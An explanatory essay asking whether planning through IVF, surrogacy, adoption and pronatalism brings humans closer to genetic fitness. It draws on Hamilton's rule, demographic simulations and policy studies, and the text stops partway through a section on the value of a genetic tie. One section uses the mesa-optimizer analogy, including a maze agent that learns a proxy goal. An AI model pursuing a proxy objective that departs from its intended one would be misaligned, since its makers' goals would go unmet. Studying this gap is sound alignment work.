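# Fertility Treatment, Adoption and Pronatalism: Does Planning Bring Humans Closer to Genetic Fitness?

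## What would it mean for planning to bring humans closer to fitness?

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common over generations when they help their bearers leave descendants. It shaped humans, but in daily life people seldom try to leave descendants and instead pursue food, sex, company, money and respect. Some people do plan carefully to have children. Infertile couples turn to in-vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and place an embryo in a uterus. Others arrange gestational surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child conceived from other people's egg and sperm for them to raise. Pronatalists believe people should have more children, and some plan large families on principle. Adoptive parents plan just as carefully, usually for a child unrelated to them.

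Planning here means choosing actions by explicit reasoning about their consequences, rather than on impulse or habit. Whether such planning brings people closer to or further from what natural selection favours is partly a question for evolutionary biology. It also matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, because alignment researchers often cite humans as an example of agents whose goals differ from what they were selected for.

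### Inclusive fitness and relatedness

An animal's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it leaves, but its genes can also spread through the offspring of relatives, who are likely to carry copies of them. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, the biologist Hamilton (1964) modelled populations in which relatives affect one another's reproduction. He called the quantity that selection tends to increase in these populations "inclusive fitness". An individual's inclusive fitness is its effect on the number of copies of its genes in later generations, through its own offspring and through help to relatives, weighted by relatedness.

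Relatedness, written r, is the probability that a gene in one individual is also in another by common descent. It is 1/2 between parent and child and between full siblings, 1/4 between aunt and niece, and 1/8 between first cousins. Hamilton's rule uses r to predict when a gene for helping will spread. It will do so if

rB > C

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up and B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help.

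Suppose a woman forgoes one child of her own to help her sister, who then raises three more children than she otherwise would. Then r = 1/2, B = 3 and C = 1, so rB is 1.5, which exceeds C, and a gene that disposed the woman to help spreads. Counting copies gives the same result. The child she gave up would have carried the gene with probability 1/2, while each of the three extra nieces and nephews carries it with probability 1/4, which makes 0.75 expected copies against 0.5. If she had helped a first cousin on the same terms, rB would be 3/8 and the gene would become less common. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* explains that a version of a gene spreads if it leaves more copies than the alternative version, regardless of whose bodies carry them.

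The r in Hamilton's rule measures how much more genetically similar two people are than the population average, so it isn't close to 1 for everybody, even though all humans share nearly all their genes. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the formula R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄), where Q is the chance that helper and recipient carry identical copies of the gene in question, and Q̄ is the same chance for two random members of the population. If Q̄ is 0.2, two full siblings have a Q of 0.6 and an R of 0.5, while two strangers have a Q of 0.2 and an R of zero.

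A child adopted from strangers adds nothing to the adoptive parents' inclusive fitness, however much the child looks like them, whereas taking in an orphaned niece can increase it. Red squirrels in the Yukon fit this pattern rather well. Field researchers found that mothers took in orphaned pups only when the pups were kin and the benefit to the pup, multiplied by its relatedness to the mother, exceeded the mother's own loss of fitness.

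The simple version of the rule assumes that the effects of different acts on fitness add up, so that a second helper contributes as much as the first. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* explains that when effects do not add up, biologists can replace r, B and C with statistical regressions, and the rule then always predicts the right direction of change. That general version is so abstract that there is room for debate about what it explains, as *The inclusive fitness controversy* acknowledges. For a family choosing whether to have another child, the simple version is probably good enough.

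### Why animals pursue proxies

Squirrels do not multiply r by B, and Hamilton wrote only that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) complained that many of their colleagues treated this appearance as a fact and searched for ways in which present behaviour raised fitness in present circumstances. They thought this got the causes wrong. Selection built an animal's mechanisms in response to past conditions, not the conditions in which the animal would later live. If its behaviour still serves its fitness, that is because the present happens to resemble the past in the respects those mechanisms depend on.

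Tooby and Cosmides's best example comes from the Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements that raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from infancy. Mating with close relatives is genetically harmful, and in ancestral conditions the children one grew up with were mostly siblings. Selection therefore seems to have produced a mechanism that treats close contact in the first years of life as a sign of kinship and dampens sexual interest. Kibbutz children had this contact with unrelated peers, so they grew up with no sexual interest in each other, even though they would have been suitable partners. They point out that one could invent many stories about how this avoidance raised the children's fitness, but the behaviour makes sense without them, as the effect of an old mechanism in a new setting.

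An animal understood in this way is usually called an "adaptation executor", in contrast to a "fitness maximizer". It wants proxies for fitness, such as sex, status or caring for a child, which correlated with fitness in ancestral conditions and may or may not do so now.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that even planning does not let people step outside their inherited mechanisms and deal with the present as it is. In their view, the mechanisms for planning have to sort each new situation into categories shaped by ancestral life, and the emotions do much of the sorting. If they are right, a couple deliberating over a third child are still using mechanisms that evolved under other conditions, but this does not settle whether the deliberation will leave them with more descendants or fewer.

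### Humans as mesa-optimizers

The gap between what selection favoured and what people want entered machine learning theory largely through *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A training procedure is an optimizer because it searches for model settings that do well at some task. Sometimes the trained model might be an optimizer too, with its own objective. The paper coined the term mesa-optimizer for such a model, from a Greek word it gives as the opposite of "meta".

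Training selects a model by its results, without directly checking its objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. In these mazes, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will do equally well. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent that seeks red things will competently make its way to those objects instead of the doors.

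"Risks from Learned Optimization" then applies this scheme to biology. Evolution is the outer optimizer, and it selects, to a first approximation, for inclusive fitness. A plant only carries out responses that evolution has already selected. A human brain searches for ways to get what the person wants, which makes it a mesa-optimizer, but hardly anyone wants to raise the frequency of their own genes. Writers on alignment usually cite contraception as an example. Sexual desire led to children in ancestral conditions, but people who understood the connection found ways to satisfy the desire without having children.

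Hubinger and colleagues also explain why selection would produce brains that pursue proxies for fitness. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain gives the same guidance while requiring almost no thought. Early humans also couldn't learn from their senses that DNA existed, so a brain that aimed at fitness directly would have needed an inborn model of genetics. Food and pain are much easier to specify because they relate directly to sensory input.

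The paper describes the comparison as an "evocative analogy" that is not expected to survive intense scrutiny. It claims only that humans pursuing their own objectives *can* do very badly by evolution's standard, and gives the decision not to have children as a possible example. This is a good deal weaker than a claim about what planning tends to do.

### The IVF counterexample

In the 2022 post *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI alignment takes place, a user named PavleMiha objected that the contraception story is incomplete. He grants that people invented condoms, but says a surprising number of them then stop using them because they find it "fun and meaningful to have children". Most people want children and not just sex, and they want them enough to go through childbirth and years of expense. Many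 will even do IVF. In his view, these people have used their general intelligence to skip the parts that feel good in the moment and go straight to passing on their genes.

IVF is a good case because it reverses contraception: couples use it to try to have a child without sex, rather than to have sex without a child. It also requires planning, because someone has to recognise the problem, find a clinic and keep the appointments.

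The example of fertility treatment shows less than it may seem to, because the longing for a baby is itself a proxy for genetic fitness. Parents at a clinic want a child, perhaps one of their own blood, but they don't necessarily care about gene copies as such. PavleMiha lists adoption among the kind things people do to the detriment of their own genes. Some of the same motives may well lead one couple to a clinic and another to adopt, even though an adopted child is usually not genetically related to the parents.

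### Direction and level

The divergence view is that planning, by default, takes an agent further from what it was selected for. The amplifier view is that planning only makes an agent better at getting what its drives and reflective values already favour. A drive is a motive that does not depend on argument, such as sexual desire or the longing for a baby. A reflective value is an aim that a person endorses after thinking about it, such as fulfilling a duty to ancestors, God or civilisation.

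A single successful IVF cycle is compatible with both views. The divergence view is about what happens by default, so someone who holds it can treat IVF as an exception and still maintain that planners as a group leave fewer copies of their genes. The amplifier view implies no general tendency either way. If it is right, planning should increase genetic fitness for people who want a baby and reduce it for people who want sex without children.

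Planning brings humans closer to fitness if an agent that plans leaves more copies of its genes than an agent with the same drives and circumstances that does not plan. If W is the inclusive fitness an agent achieves, the direction of planning's effect is the sign of W(planning) − W(no planning).

Holding circumstances fixed means both agents live in the same world, with the same clinics, contraceptives and rents. Otherwise we would attribute the work of generations of chemists and doctors to one couple's planning. Reflective values are harder to classify. An agent that never reasons has hardly any to act on, so their influence on family size counts as part of the effect of planning. The sign of that effect alone therefore cannot decide between the two views, so we also need to know what the planners wanted.

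Whether planning moves an agent closer to its maximum fitness (direction) is separate from how far the agent remains from that maximum (level). The remaining distance, W(maximum) − W(planning), is the agent's divergence. Suppose, using invented numbers and counting children in place of gene copies, that a woman with blocked fallopian tubes would have no children without planning and has one through IVF. She could have had eight by devoting her whole income to treatment and surrogates. Planning moved her one child closer to the maximum, and she remains seven short. A fertile couple with the same maximum would have had six children by habit and impulse, but they use contraception and have two. Planning moved them four children further from the maximum and left them six short, yet they still have more children than the woman who had IVF.

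Arguments about the "Pretty Good" post tend to confuse how many children people have with how planning changes that number. When a commenter objected that almost all men pass up sperm donation, which could give them far more offspring, PavleMiha agreed that people do not maximize. He had meant only that they still have some children when they could have none, and he compared humanity to a paperclip-making AI that turns out a few million paperclips and then gets distracted by YouTube. The commenter was comparing the number of children people have with the maximum possible, while PavleMiha was comparing it with zero. Neither comparison shows how many children the same people would have had without planning.

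## Does IVF add births once people plan around it?

Researchers have estimated how many children people would have had without IVF. Demographers have simulated women's lives with and without treatment, and economists have studied what happened to marriages and births after governments made treatment cheaper. The demographers mostly assume that people start trying for a child at the same age whether or not IVF exists, but the economists' results suggest that some women start later because they expect IVF to be available if they need it.

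### How IVF works

An IVF cycle begins with hormone injections, usually for a week or two, which make the ovaries ripen several eggs at once instead of the usual one a month. A doctor then collects the eggs through the wall of the vagina with a fine needle. In the laboratory, an embryologist either mixes the eggs with sperm or injects a single sperm into each egg, a variant called ICSI that helps when the man's sperm are few or weak. The fertilised eggs grow in an incubator for up to about six days, and then the doctor places one embryo, or sometimes two, in the uterus. The clinic can freeze any other embryos that are developing well, so a second attempt does not require another egg collection.

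IVF can fail at every step. Some eggs don't fertilise, some embryos stop growing, and many embryos that reach the uterus never implant or end in miscarriage. Most of these failures become more common as women and their eggs get older.

Lazzari, Potančoková and colleagues (2023), in *Projecting the Contribution of Assisted Reproductive Technology to Completed Cohort Fertility*, used data from a registry to which every Australian fertility clinic must report. They calculated the share of women treated at a given age who had a baby as a result, whether they had one cycle or several. The share was about 40% in the early thirties and about 5% by 45. Among women aged 46 to 49, it rose from 3.6% in 2011 to 15.6% in 2017, probably because more women used eggs from younger donors or eggs they had frozen earlier, rather than because results with older eggs improved.

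Success rates with a woman's own fresh eggs may not have changed much since 2017. Granholm, Cantineau and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Microsimulation reveals that medically assisted reproduction is unlikely to compensate for cohort fertility decline* that Dutch pregnancy rates have been stable since the mid-2000s, and see little evidence that recent laboratory innovations improve results. They also cite a finding that above age 40, the pregnancy rate with treatment is only 10% higher than among couples who keep trying without it.

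Failed cycles add to the cost of each birth. On average, a birth costs as much as three cycles if one cycle in three succeeds, and as much as twenty if one in twenty does. In the United States in 1992, an IVF birth cost between $44,000 and $212,000. Better technology and competition between clinics have since brought costs down. Patients often pay only part of the bill. Australia's public insurance scheme, for example, covers about two-thirds of the cost for an unlimited number of cycles.

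Registries group IVF and its variants as assisted reproductive technology (ART), meaning any fertility treatment that handles eggs or embryos in the laboratory. In 2018, ART accounted for less than 1% of births in Ireland and Lithuania, 5–6% in Denmark and Austria, and over 9% in Spain. Much of this variation comes from differences in law and insurance. In the Netherlands, the share rose from about 1% in 1996 to over 3% in 2021.

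The share is far higher among older mothers. *The contribution of medically assisted reproduction to total, age-, and parity-specific fertility* (Burgio, Castagnaro and colleagues, 2025) covers insemination as well as IVF in Italy. In 2022 these treatments contributed 3.7% of the country's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through that year's birth rates at every age. The contribution was 16% for women aged 40 and over, and 31% for first births at those ages.

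Assisted reproduction has led to at least 12 million births worldwide, according to a 2023 estimate reported in *Investigating the Association of Assisted Reproduction Techniques and Adverse Perinatal Outcomes*. That is the total since the first IVF birth in 1978. About as many children are born worldwide every five weeks.

The effect IVF could have on birth rates is also limited, because infertility causes only part of their decline. In *Infertility services in the context of decreasing total fertility rates* (Mburu, Kiarie and Allotey, 2025), three World Health Organization researchers warn against confusing infertility with falling birth rates. Birth rates have fallen mostly because people have fewer children, have them later, or have none, and IVF can help only those who try to conceive and fail.

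### Counted births and added births

A registry counts a birth as an ART birth if the pregnancy followed treatment. *How effective is assisted reproduction technology* points out that the treatment can be credited with all of these births only if every patient was sterile. But many patients are subfertile, meaning they have a low chance of conceiving in any given month, and some would have had a child by trying for longer.

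In *Can assisted reproduction technology compensate for the natural decline in fertility*, the demographer Henri Leridon used a simulation to show how common this could be. He combined monthly chances of conceiving with the risk of miscarriage and the chance of becoming permanently sterile. The table gives the share of women who, without treatment, conceive a pregnancy that ends in a live birth. The last column is calculated from the other two.

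| Age when she starts trying | Within 1 year | Within 4 years | Of those still waiting after 1 year, share who succeed by year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 91% | 64% |
| 35 | 66% | 84% | 53% |
| 40 | 44% | 64% | 36% |

Doctors usually diagnose infertility after a year of trying. If a clinic treated every 30-year-old who had tried for a year without conceiving, nearly two-thirds of its patients would have conceived within another three years without treatment. Clinics tend to select harder cases, so the share of births after treatment that would have happened anyway should be smaller.

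Granholm and colleagues estimated how many births from assisted reproduction would have happened without it. They simulated a million Dutch women born between 1974 and 1984, month by month from age 15 to 55, using data on education, partnerships, contraception and the number of children people wanted. With treatment available, assisted reproduction (including insemination) produced 64 children per 1,000 women, or 3.7% of all births. They then reran the simulation without treatment, so the same couples had to keep trying on their own. Completed fertility, the number of children women have had by the end of their reproductive years, fell from 1.735 to 1.692 per woman. Treatment therefore added 43 children per 1,000 women, about two-thirds of the 64 it produced. Similar corrections in studies of Danish and Norwegian women reduced the estimated contribution of ART by 15–50% and 35–52%, respectively.

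In the Dutch model, most of the gap between counted and added births may be due to insemination rather than IVF. Insemination produced 1.3 of the 3.7 percentage points, about the size of the whole gap, but changing the number of insemination cycles had no visible effect on completed fertility. Granholm and colleagues do not entirely trust this result, because the clinical data on insemination are poor and they had to borrow some figures from Denmark. Still, it makes sense that a larger share of IVF births would be added births. In the simulation, couples moved on to IVF only if their monthly chance of conceiving was below 0.8%, and few such couples will have a child by waiting another year or two.

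Leridon later applied his model to French women born in 1975. In N-IUSSP's *Effects of first birth postponement and assisted reproductive technology on completed fertility*, he reports that ART added only about 0.02 children per woman. He thinks a large share of French ART births, probably most, would have happened without treatment, though sometimes much later.

Much of the large gap between the French and Dutch estimates comes from different assumptions about how many eligible couples go to a clinic. Leridon assumed about a third, and Granholm and colleagues about 73%. If everyone eligible is treated, treatment adds 0.05 children per woman in the French model and just under 0.06 in the Dutch one, which is quite good agreement for two models with different data. Together, the estimates suggest that ART adds between 2 and 6 children for every 100 women if people's plans stay the same.

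Twins also complicate the count, because the second twin is an extra child for a couple who wanted one but only arrives sooner for a couple who wanted two. ART patients are more likely to have twins because doctors sometimes transfer more than one embryo, which carries health risks for the mother and the babies, as Sunderam, Kissin and colleagues (2022) describe in *Assisted Reproductive Technology Surveillance*. In Australia, the rate of multiple births after ART fell from 22.1% in 2000 to 2.9% in 2017, which is still about double the rate for all conceptions.

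### Recovering the births lost to waiting

Leridon's table also shows that 91 of 100 women who start trying at 30 succeed within four years, but only 64 of 100 who start at 40 do. To make up the difference, IVF would have to work for 27 of the remaining 36, or three in four. By then these women are 44, and in Australia only about one in twenty women treated at 45 had a baby. Most would go to a clinic sooner, but even at 40 their chances would be well below those of a woman in her early thirties. ART can't fully compensate for the decline in fertility with age, because its own success rate declines with age too.

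The effect on a whole generation depends on how many women wait and for how long. French women born in 1945 had their first child at 24 on average and ended up with 2.22 children. Those born in 1975 had their first at 28 and will probably end up with about 2.01. When Leridon moved the older generation's partnerships four years later and changed nothing else, completed fertility also fell to about 2.01. Waiting may not have caused the whole actual decline, since contraception also improved and people's ideal number of children changed. But if a four-year delay lowers fertility by 0.21 children per woman and ART adds 0.02, ART recovers about a tenth of the loss. If everyone eligible used it, it would recover about a quarter.

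The projections for Australia look more favourable. Lazzari and colleagues calculated the ART birth rate at each age as

ART births per woman = t × s

where t is the share of all women of that age who receive treatment and s is the share of treated women who have a baby. They projected that at ages 35 to 40 treatment would rise from 18 women per 1,000 in 2006 to 26 in 2022. If 30% of those 26 had a baby, ART would contribute about 8 births per 1,000 women at each of these ages.

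They then added up ART births across all ages for women born between 1968 and 1986, under five assumptions about the future. ART accounts for 2.1% of the completed fertility of women born in 1968. For those born in 1986, the projections range from 4.7%, if nothing changed after 2017, to 5.7%, if all women over 40 switched to frozen or donor eggs. Growing demand for treatment raised ART's share more than improving success rates did.

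Lazzari and colleagues also compared each generation with the women born in 1968. By the age of 30, the women born in 1986 had had an average of 0.27 fewer children, excluding ART births. They would make up only 24% of that shortfall at later ages without ART, compared with 59% if ART use and success rates rose.

These numbers are best read as an upper bound, because Lazzari and colleagues assume that no ART birth would have happened without treatment, which they acknowledge is false for some couples. Reducing the 4.7–5.7% by a third, as in the Netherlands, would give about 3–4%, though that reduction may be too large because the Australian figures leave out insemination. Lazzari and colleagues also note that ART may encourage couples to stay childless for longer, in which case ART itself causes part of the shortfall at age 30.

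The Dutch simulation shows why ART's share of births is a poor measure of whether it makes up for delayed childbearing. Granholm and colleagues assumed ideal conditions, in which every infertile couple who still wanted a child received treatment and there was no upper age limit. They then raised the age at which women moved in with a partner by five years. ART's share of births rose from 5.5% to 8.0% because more women needed treatment, but completed fertility fell by 0.16 children per woman because clinics could help a smaller share of those who needed it.

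### Insurance mandates in the United States

Between 1985 and 1991, six American states (Maryland, Arkansas, Hawaii, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Illinois) required health insurers to cover infertility treatment, including IVF. Birth rates among older women and the number of twins then rose in those states. This is what one would expect if the mandates simply helped infertile couples pay for treatment.

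Economists then asked whether younger women had changed their plans. They used a method called synthetic control, which compares the six states with a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights so that first-time mothers in the two groups matched before the mandates. If the groups diverge afterwards, the mandates are a plausible cause.

Ten to sixteen years after the mandates, the average age at first birth was three to five months higher than in the stand-in. Some of this gap arises because a 41-year-old who has her first baby through IVF raises the average even if nobody else changes her plans. But that effect should appear quickly and then level off, whereas the gap kept growing. Women with up to five years of coverage by the age of 30 were somewhat more likely to have had a child by then, but those with six to ten years were less likely, by about one to three percentage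 points. These younger women had known about the coverage while they were still making their plans.

Clinics may have been scarce at first, and the gap may have grown because they became more common and cheaper. The economists could not separate this effect from women deliberately waiting to have children, although scarcity doesn't explain why fewer women had a child by 30.

The same economists looked at how many biological children women had by age 44 and found no statistically significant effect of the mandates. The estimates were positive for the first five years of coverage and then turned negative, with wide margins of error throughout. In some versions of the analysis, the effect was significantly negative in the three states with the most generous coverage (Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island).

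The data are compatible with waiting having cancelled all the births that IVF added, which is more or less what the economists conclude, but also with a small gain or a small loss. In the simulations above, even a perfect treatment programme adds only about six children per 100 women, and an analysis with such wide margins of error could easily miss a gain of that size. Many women in these states weren't covered anyway, because federal law exempts employers who insure their own staff from the state mandates. The survey also recorded only where women lived at the time, so some of them may have spent their twenties in a state without a mandate.

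Gershoni and Low (2020) also caution in *The Power of Time* that Americans often move between states, so a state's insurance mandate might attract women who already planned to put their careers first, without changing anyone's plans. And a woman of 22 may not know what her state requires insurers to cover.

### Free IVF in Israel

Israel is a better place to look for changed plans, because the policy there was national and widely known. In 1994 the Israeli parliament made IVF free for up to two children per couple, regardless of income, marital status or age. IVF deliveries more than tripled within three years. By 2002, Israeli clinics performed 1,657 treatment cycles a year per million people, compared with 126 in the United States, according to the American Economic Association's research summary *How IVF changed Israel’s marriage market* (2021).

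Gershoni and Low (2021), in *Older Yet Fairer*, compared Jewish-Israeli women with two groups that the policy should have affected much less. One was Jewish-Israeli men, who live in the same culture and economy but can have children until much later in life. The other was Arab-Israeli women, who were unlikely to use IVF at the time because of religious restrictions. Until 1994, the average age at first marriage moved in parallel for men and women. Women's average age then rose by about a quarter of a year relative to men's, and this relative increase grew slowly over the next fifteen years. The comparison with Arab-Israeli women gave a similar result, and age at first birth also increased.

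Two changes seem to have produced this. Young women put off marriage, and more women married at older ages, perhaps partly because men had changed their minds about whether an older wife could have children. The second change could well have added births, since some of these women might otherwise have stayed single and childless.

In their companion paper on education, Gershoni and Low found that Jewish-Israeli women completed more college and graduate degrees after the policy change. Graduate degrees increased faster, as one would expect if the fertility deadline had mainly discouraged long courses of study. There was no such jump in high-school completion, which has little to do with planning for children. The gaps between men and women in full-time work, prestigious occupations and income also narrowed. Most of these women had not used IVF and might never need it, but having access to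 it worked as a kind of insurance.

Neither comparison group is perfect. If women marry later, some of their future husbands will too, so comparing women with men would understate the effect. Arab-Israeli women do not have to serve in the army and tend to start their studies and families earlier, so their lives might have changed at a different pace for other reasons. Both comparisons show an effect in the same direction, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

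A more serious limitation for the question of fitness is that these results are about timing, and a woman who marries at 25 instead of 24 may have just as many children. Israel still has one of the highest birth rates in the industrialised world. Free IVF is unlikely to be the main reason, but it evidently hasn't prevented a high birth rate.

### How long a wait cancels the gain?

The Dutch simulation lets us estimate how much waiting to have children would cancel out the births that treatment adds. Without treatment, 1,000 women have 1,692 children. If every infertile couple who still wants a child gets treatment, and no woman changes her plans, the total rises to about 1,750, a gain of almost 60.

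Now suppose that, because treatment is available, these women all move in with a partner one year later than they otherwise would. This reduces the number of children they have by about 20, to 1,730, which is still more than if treatment did not exist. A three-year delay reduces it by about 80, to 1,670. That is about 20 fewer than without treatment, even though the clinics are busier than they would be with no delay. The break-even point is a delay of a little over two years. With a five-year delay, the total falls to about 1,590.

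| Treatment | Delay | Children per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,692 |
| All eligible couples | None | about 1,750 |
| All eligible couples | 1 year | about 1,730 |
| All eligible couples | 3 years | about 1,670 |
| All eligible couples | 5 years | about 1,590 |

Actual delays have been shorter than two years. The American mandates raised the average age at first birth by three to five months, which at the rate in the table would mean a loss of fewer than 10 children per 1,000 women. In Israel the initial delay was about three months. If waiting reduced births only through declining fertility, these delays would offset only a small part of the gain from a programme that reached everyone.

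Waiting may also reduce the number of children women want, which the simulation holds fixed when it delays partnerships. A woman who might have wanted two or three children at 28 may decide that one is enough if she first thinks seriously about it at 36, with a demanding job. IVF cannot recover births that people no longer want, and a model like this one does not count them as a loss from waiting. The cancellation in the example also requires that IVF itself causes the delay. Most women who have children late do so for other reasons, such as study, housing or the lack of a partner, and for them IVF makes up part of a loss that would have occurred anyway.

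### One technique, several wishes

Free IVF changes people's circumstances, so the studies from Israel and the United States do not directly measure the effect of planning on fitness. They come fairly close, however. Someone who never plans does not make an appointment at a clinic, and doesn't postpone marriage at 24 because of a treatment she could have at 40. Her number of children should be about the same whether or not IVF exists. Whatever free IVF does to births, it therefore does through people who plan, and

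change in the effect of planning = W(planning, with IVF) − W(planning, without IVF).

If people's plans stay as they were, this is a small positive number, between 0.02 and 0.06 children per woman. Once they plan around IVF it is probably smaller. It seems more likely to be positive than negative at the delays seen so far, but the evidence on completed fertility is too noisy to be sure. (Counting children also flatters IVF slightly, because a child from a donor egg does not carry the genes of the woman who gives birth.)

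This near-zero average combines two different uses of IVF. It gives a 37-year-old couple who have tried to conceive for three years a chance of having a baby. Its availability also makes it less risky for a 22-year-old student to spend her twenties on a doctorate. Both the couple and the student are reasoning well about consequences, but the couple will probably have more descendants than they would have had without IVF, and the student may have fewer.

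The amplifier view predicts this. The technique moved people in different directions, depending on what they already wanted. The education results are the best evidence, because they show women using the extra time for something they had apparently wanted but could not safely pursue. A stricter test would be to record what each woman wanted before the policy changed, and then check whether those who mainly wanted children had more of them.

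Someone who holds the divergence view could reply that the long run matters more. Infertile couples benefit immediately, while the habit of waiting spreads slowly, and the delays in both the United States and Israel grew over the years. If this continued, access to IVF would eventually prevent more births than it added. The negative estimates from Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island are consistent with this, but they appear only in some versions of the analysis, and I know of no reason in the data to prefer them.

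People also plan around the details of the rules. Czech public insurance stops paying for treatment at age 39, and *The influence of the increasing use of assisted reproduction technologies* describes how women time their treatment to use this coverage. Between 2013 and 2020, births from ART grew fastest among women aged 35 to 39, who by 2020 had caught up with those aged 30 to 34. These women are willing to go through treatment to have a child, but some have it later than would be best for their chances.

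A woman who freezes her eggs at 32 generally wants a child of her own, but not yet. The eggs don't age while frozen, so at 42 they give her a better chance of having a child than fresh ones would. Lazzari and colleagues note that many people care about being biologically related to their children, which may make egg freezing more acceptable than using a donor, and its use in Australia has increased dramatically despite the cost. A frozen egg adds a birth only if she returns to use it, it survives thawing and leads to a live birth, and she couldn't have conceived without it. If she would otherwise have started trying at 33, the eggs must first make up for any births she missed by waiting nine years.

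## What do people want when they use a donor, a surrogate or adoption?

In ordinary reproduction, the people who pass on their genes usually also raise the child, and one of them carries it, so it is hard to tell which part they wanted. Donors, surrogates and adoption let people have some of these parts without the others. Someone who mainly wanted to pass on their genes might hire a surrogate but would not want an unrelated donor's egg or sperm in place of their own. Someone who mainly wanted to raise a child would accept a surrogate or a donor, or adopt. These choices are an imperfect test of motive because price, law and a partner's wishes also affect them, but researchers have also asked people directly.

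### Who is related to the child

The table gives each adult's relatedness to the child, assuming that the two partners are unrelated to each other.

| Route | Intended mother | Intended father | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple's own egg and sperm, unrelated surrogate | 1/2 | 1/2 | Surrogate: 0 |
| Unrelated donor's egg, father's sperm | 0 | 1/2 | Egg donor: 1/2 |
| Egg from the mother's full sister, father's sperm | 1/4 | 1/2 | Sister: 1/2 |
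| Mother's egg, unrelated donor's sperm | 1/2 | 0 | Sperm donor: 1/2 |
| Embryo from another couple | 0 | 0 | Each genetic parent: 1/2 |
| Adopted child of strangers | about 0 | about 0 | Each birth parent: 1/2 |
| Adopted child of the mother's full sister | 1/4 | 0 | Each birth parent: 1/2 |

Pregnancy does not change genetic relatedness, so a woman who gives birth to a child from an unrelated donor's egg is no more closely related to the child than if she had adopted it.

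The two rows with a relatedness of 1/4 have very different effects on fitness. A child from a sister's egg would not otherwise exist, so the mother gains the full 1/4, half what she would gain from a child conceived with her own egg. Her sister gains 1/2, as much as from any other child of hers, in return for hormone injections and an egg collection.

An orphaned niece, on the other hand, already exists, and so do her copies of the family's genes. An aunt who adopts her gains only

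r × improvement in the niece's prospects

where "prospects" can stand for the niece's chance of growing up and having a family. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this chance is 80% if her grandparents raise her and 95% if her aunt does. The aunt gains 1/4 × 0.15, or about 0.04, compared with about 1/2 for a child of her own. Even if the niece would certainly have died without her, the aunt gains no more than 1/4. Adopting a niece is therefore a poor exchange for a child of one's own, at least as far as genes are concerned. It can still be worthwhile for an aunt who cannot have more children, because she gives up very little.

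### Surrogacy

A gestational surrogate carries an embryo created by IVF with eggs and sperm from the intended parents or donors. After the birth, a contract, court order or adoption makes the intended parents the baby's legal parents. Some countries allow surrogates to earn a fee, some allow only expenses, and others ban surrogacy. Many arrangements cross borders and no registry covers them all, so worldwide numbers are uncertain.

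Surrogacy lets a woman have a genetic child if she has no uterus or if pregnancy would endanger her. Male couples and single men also use it, with a donor's egg. The 21 men interviewed for *Single fathers’ experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy* had to make arrangements abroad and did not always find the process transparent. Most looked for good health and a pleasing general appearance in an egg donor, which would suit a man who cared only about his genes. But 13 of the men also used a donor the child could later identify, which does not help a father pass on his genes. They were probably thinking about what the child might want to know one day.

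A male couple has to decide whose sperm to use, because only one man can be the genetic father of each child. *Gay fathers' motivations for and feelings about surrogacy* draws on data from 35 genetic fathers, 32 non-genetic fathers and five who did not know which they were. The ways couples decided included taking turns, both providing sperm, choosing the man to whom it mattered more, and combining one man's sperm with an egg from a sister. If she is the other man's sister, both men are genetically related to the child, the father by 1/2 and his partner by 1/4.

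The 32 non-genetic fathers helped arrange a costly pregnancy and then raised a child who did not carry their genes. Some may have expected to be the genetic father of a second child. Others may have wanted to adopt but been unable to, so a couple's use of a surrogate does not by itself show that they preferred a genetic child to an adopted one. The researchers recorded whether each man had first considered or attempted adoption.

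In some female couples, one woman provides the egg and the other carries the pregnancy. *Female couples undergoing assisted reproduction* reports on a survey of 117 couples, some of whom did this. More than three-quarters of the women found it easy or very easy to choose their treatment and roles, and those who split the roles did not find it harder than the others. If both women had mainly wanted to pass on their genes, more of them would probably have found the choice hard, since each pregnancy passes on the genes of only one of them.

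A surrogate is usually unrelated to the baby, so she goes through the most physically demanding part of reproduction without passing on her genes, and she may have to delay a pregnancy of her own. If she already has all the children she wants, surrogacy probably reduces her fitness only slightly, and she may spend her fee on those children. A woman who carries her sister's baby does better, because the baby is a niece or nephew who would not otherwise exist and who shares 1/4 of her genes. Her own child would share 1/2, so she gains overall unless the pregnancy reduces her own number of children by more than half a child.

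### How much do infertile people want a genetic child?

Couples who cannot use their own eggs or sperm can often use a donor's. *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women*, by Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues (2017), cites registry data from 2011 showing that fewer than 10% of treatment cycles in Europe used donor eggs or sperm. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of donors and perhaps also to the value people place on a genetic tie.

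To find out how much people value genetic parenthood, they sent questionnaires to both partners in 201 heterosexual couples who had recently had their first appointment at one of two Belgian fertility clinics. About half of those asked, 104 women and 91 men, replied. They were asked how important it was that the child be genetically their own, and how important it was that the child be genetically their partner's. The percentages below combine men's and women's answers.

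| How important is the genetic tie? | To oneself | To one's partner |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial: would want only such a child | 35% | 43% |
| Important: would probably not want any other | 31% | 29% |
| Preferable: would consider another child if necessary | 31% | 26% |
| Not important | 2% | 2% |

Almost all respondents preferred a genetic child. If they couldn't have one, about a third would want no other child, about a third probably wouldn't want one, and about a third would at least consider it.

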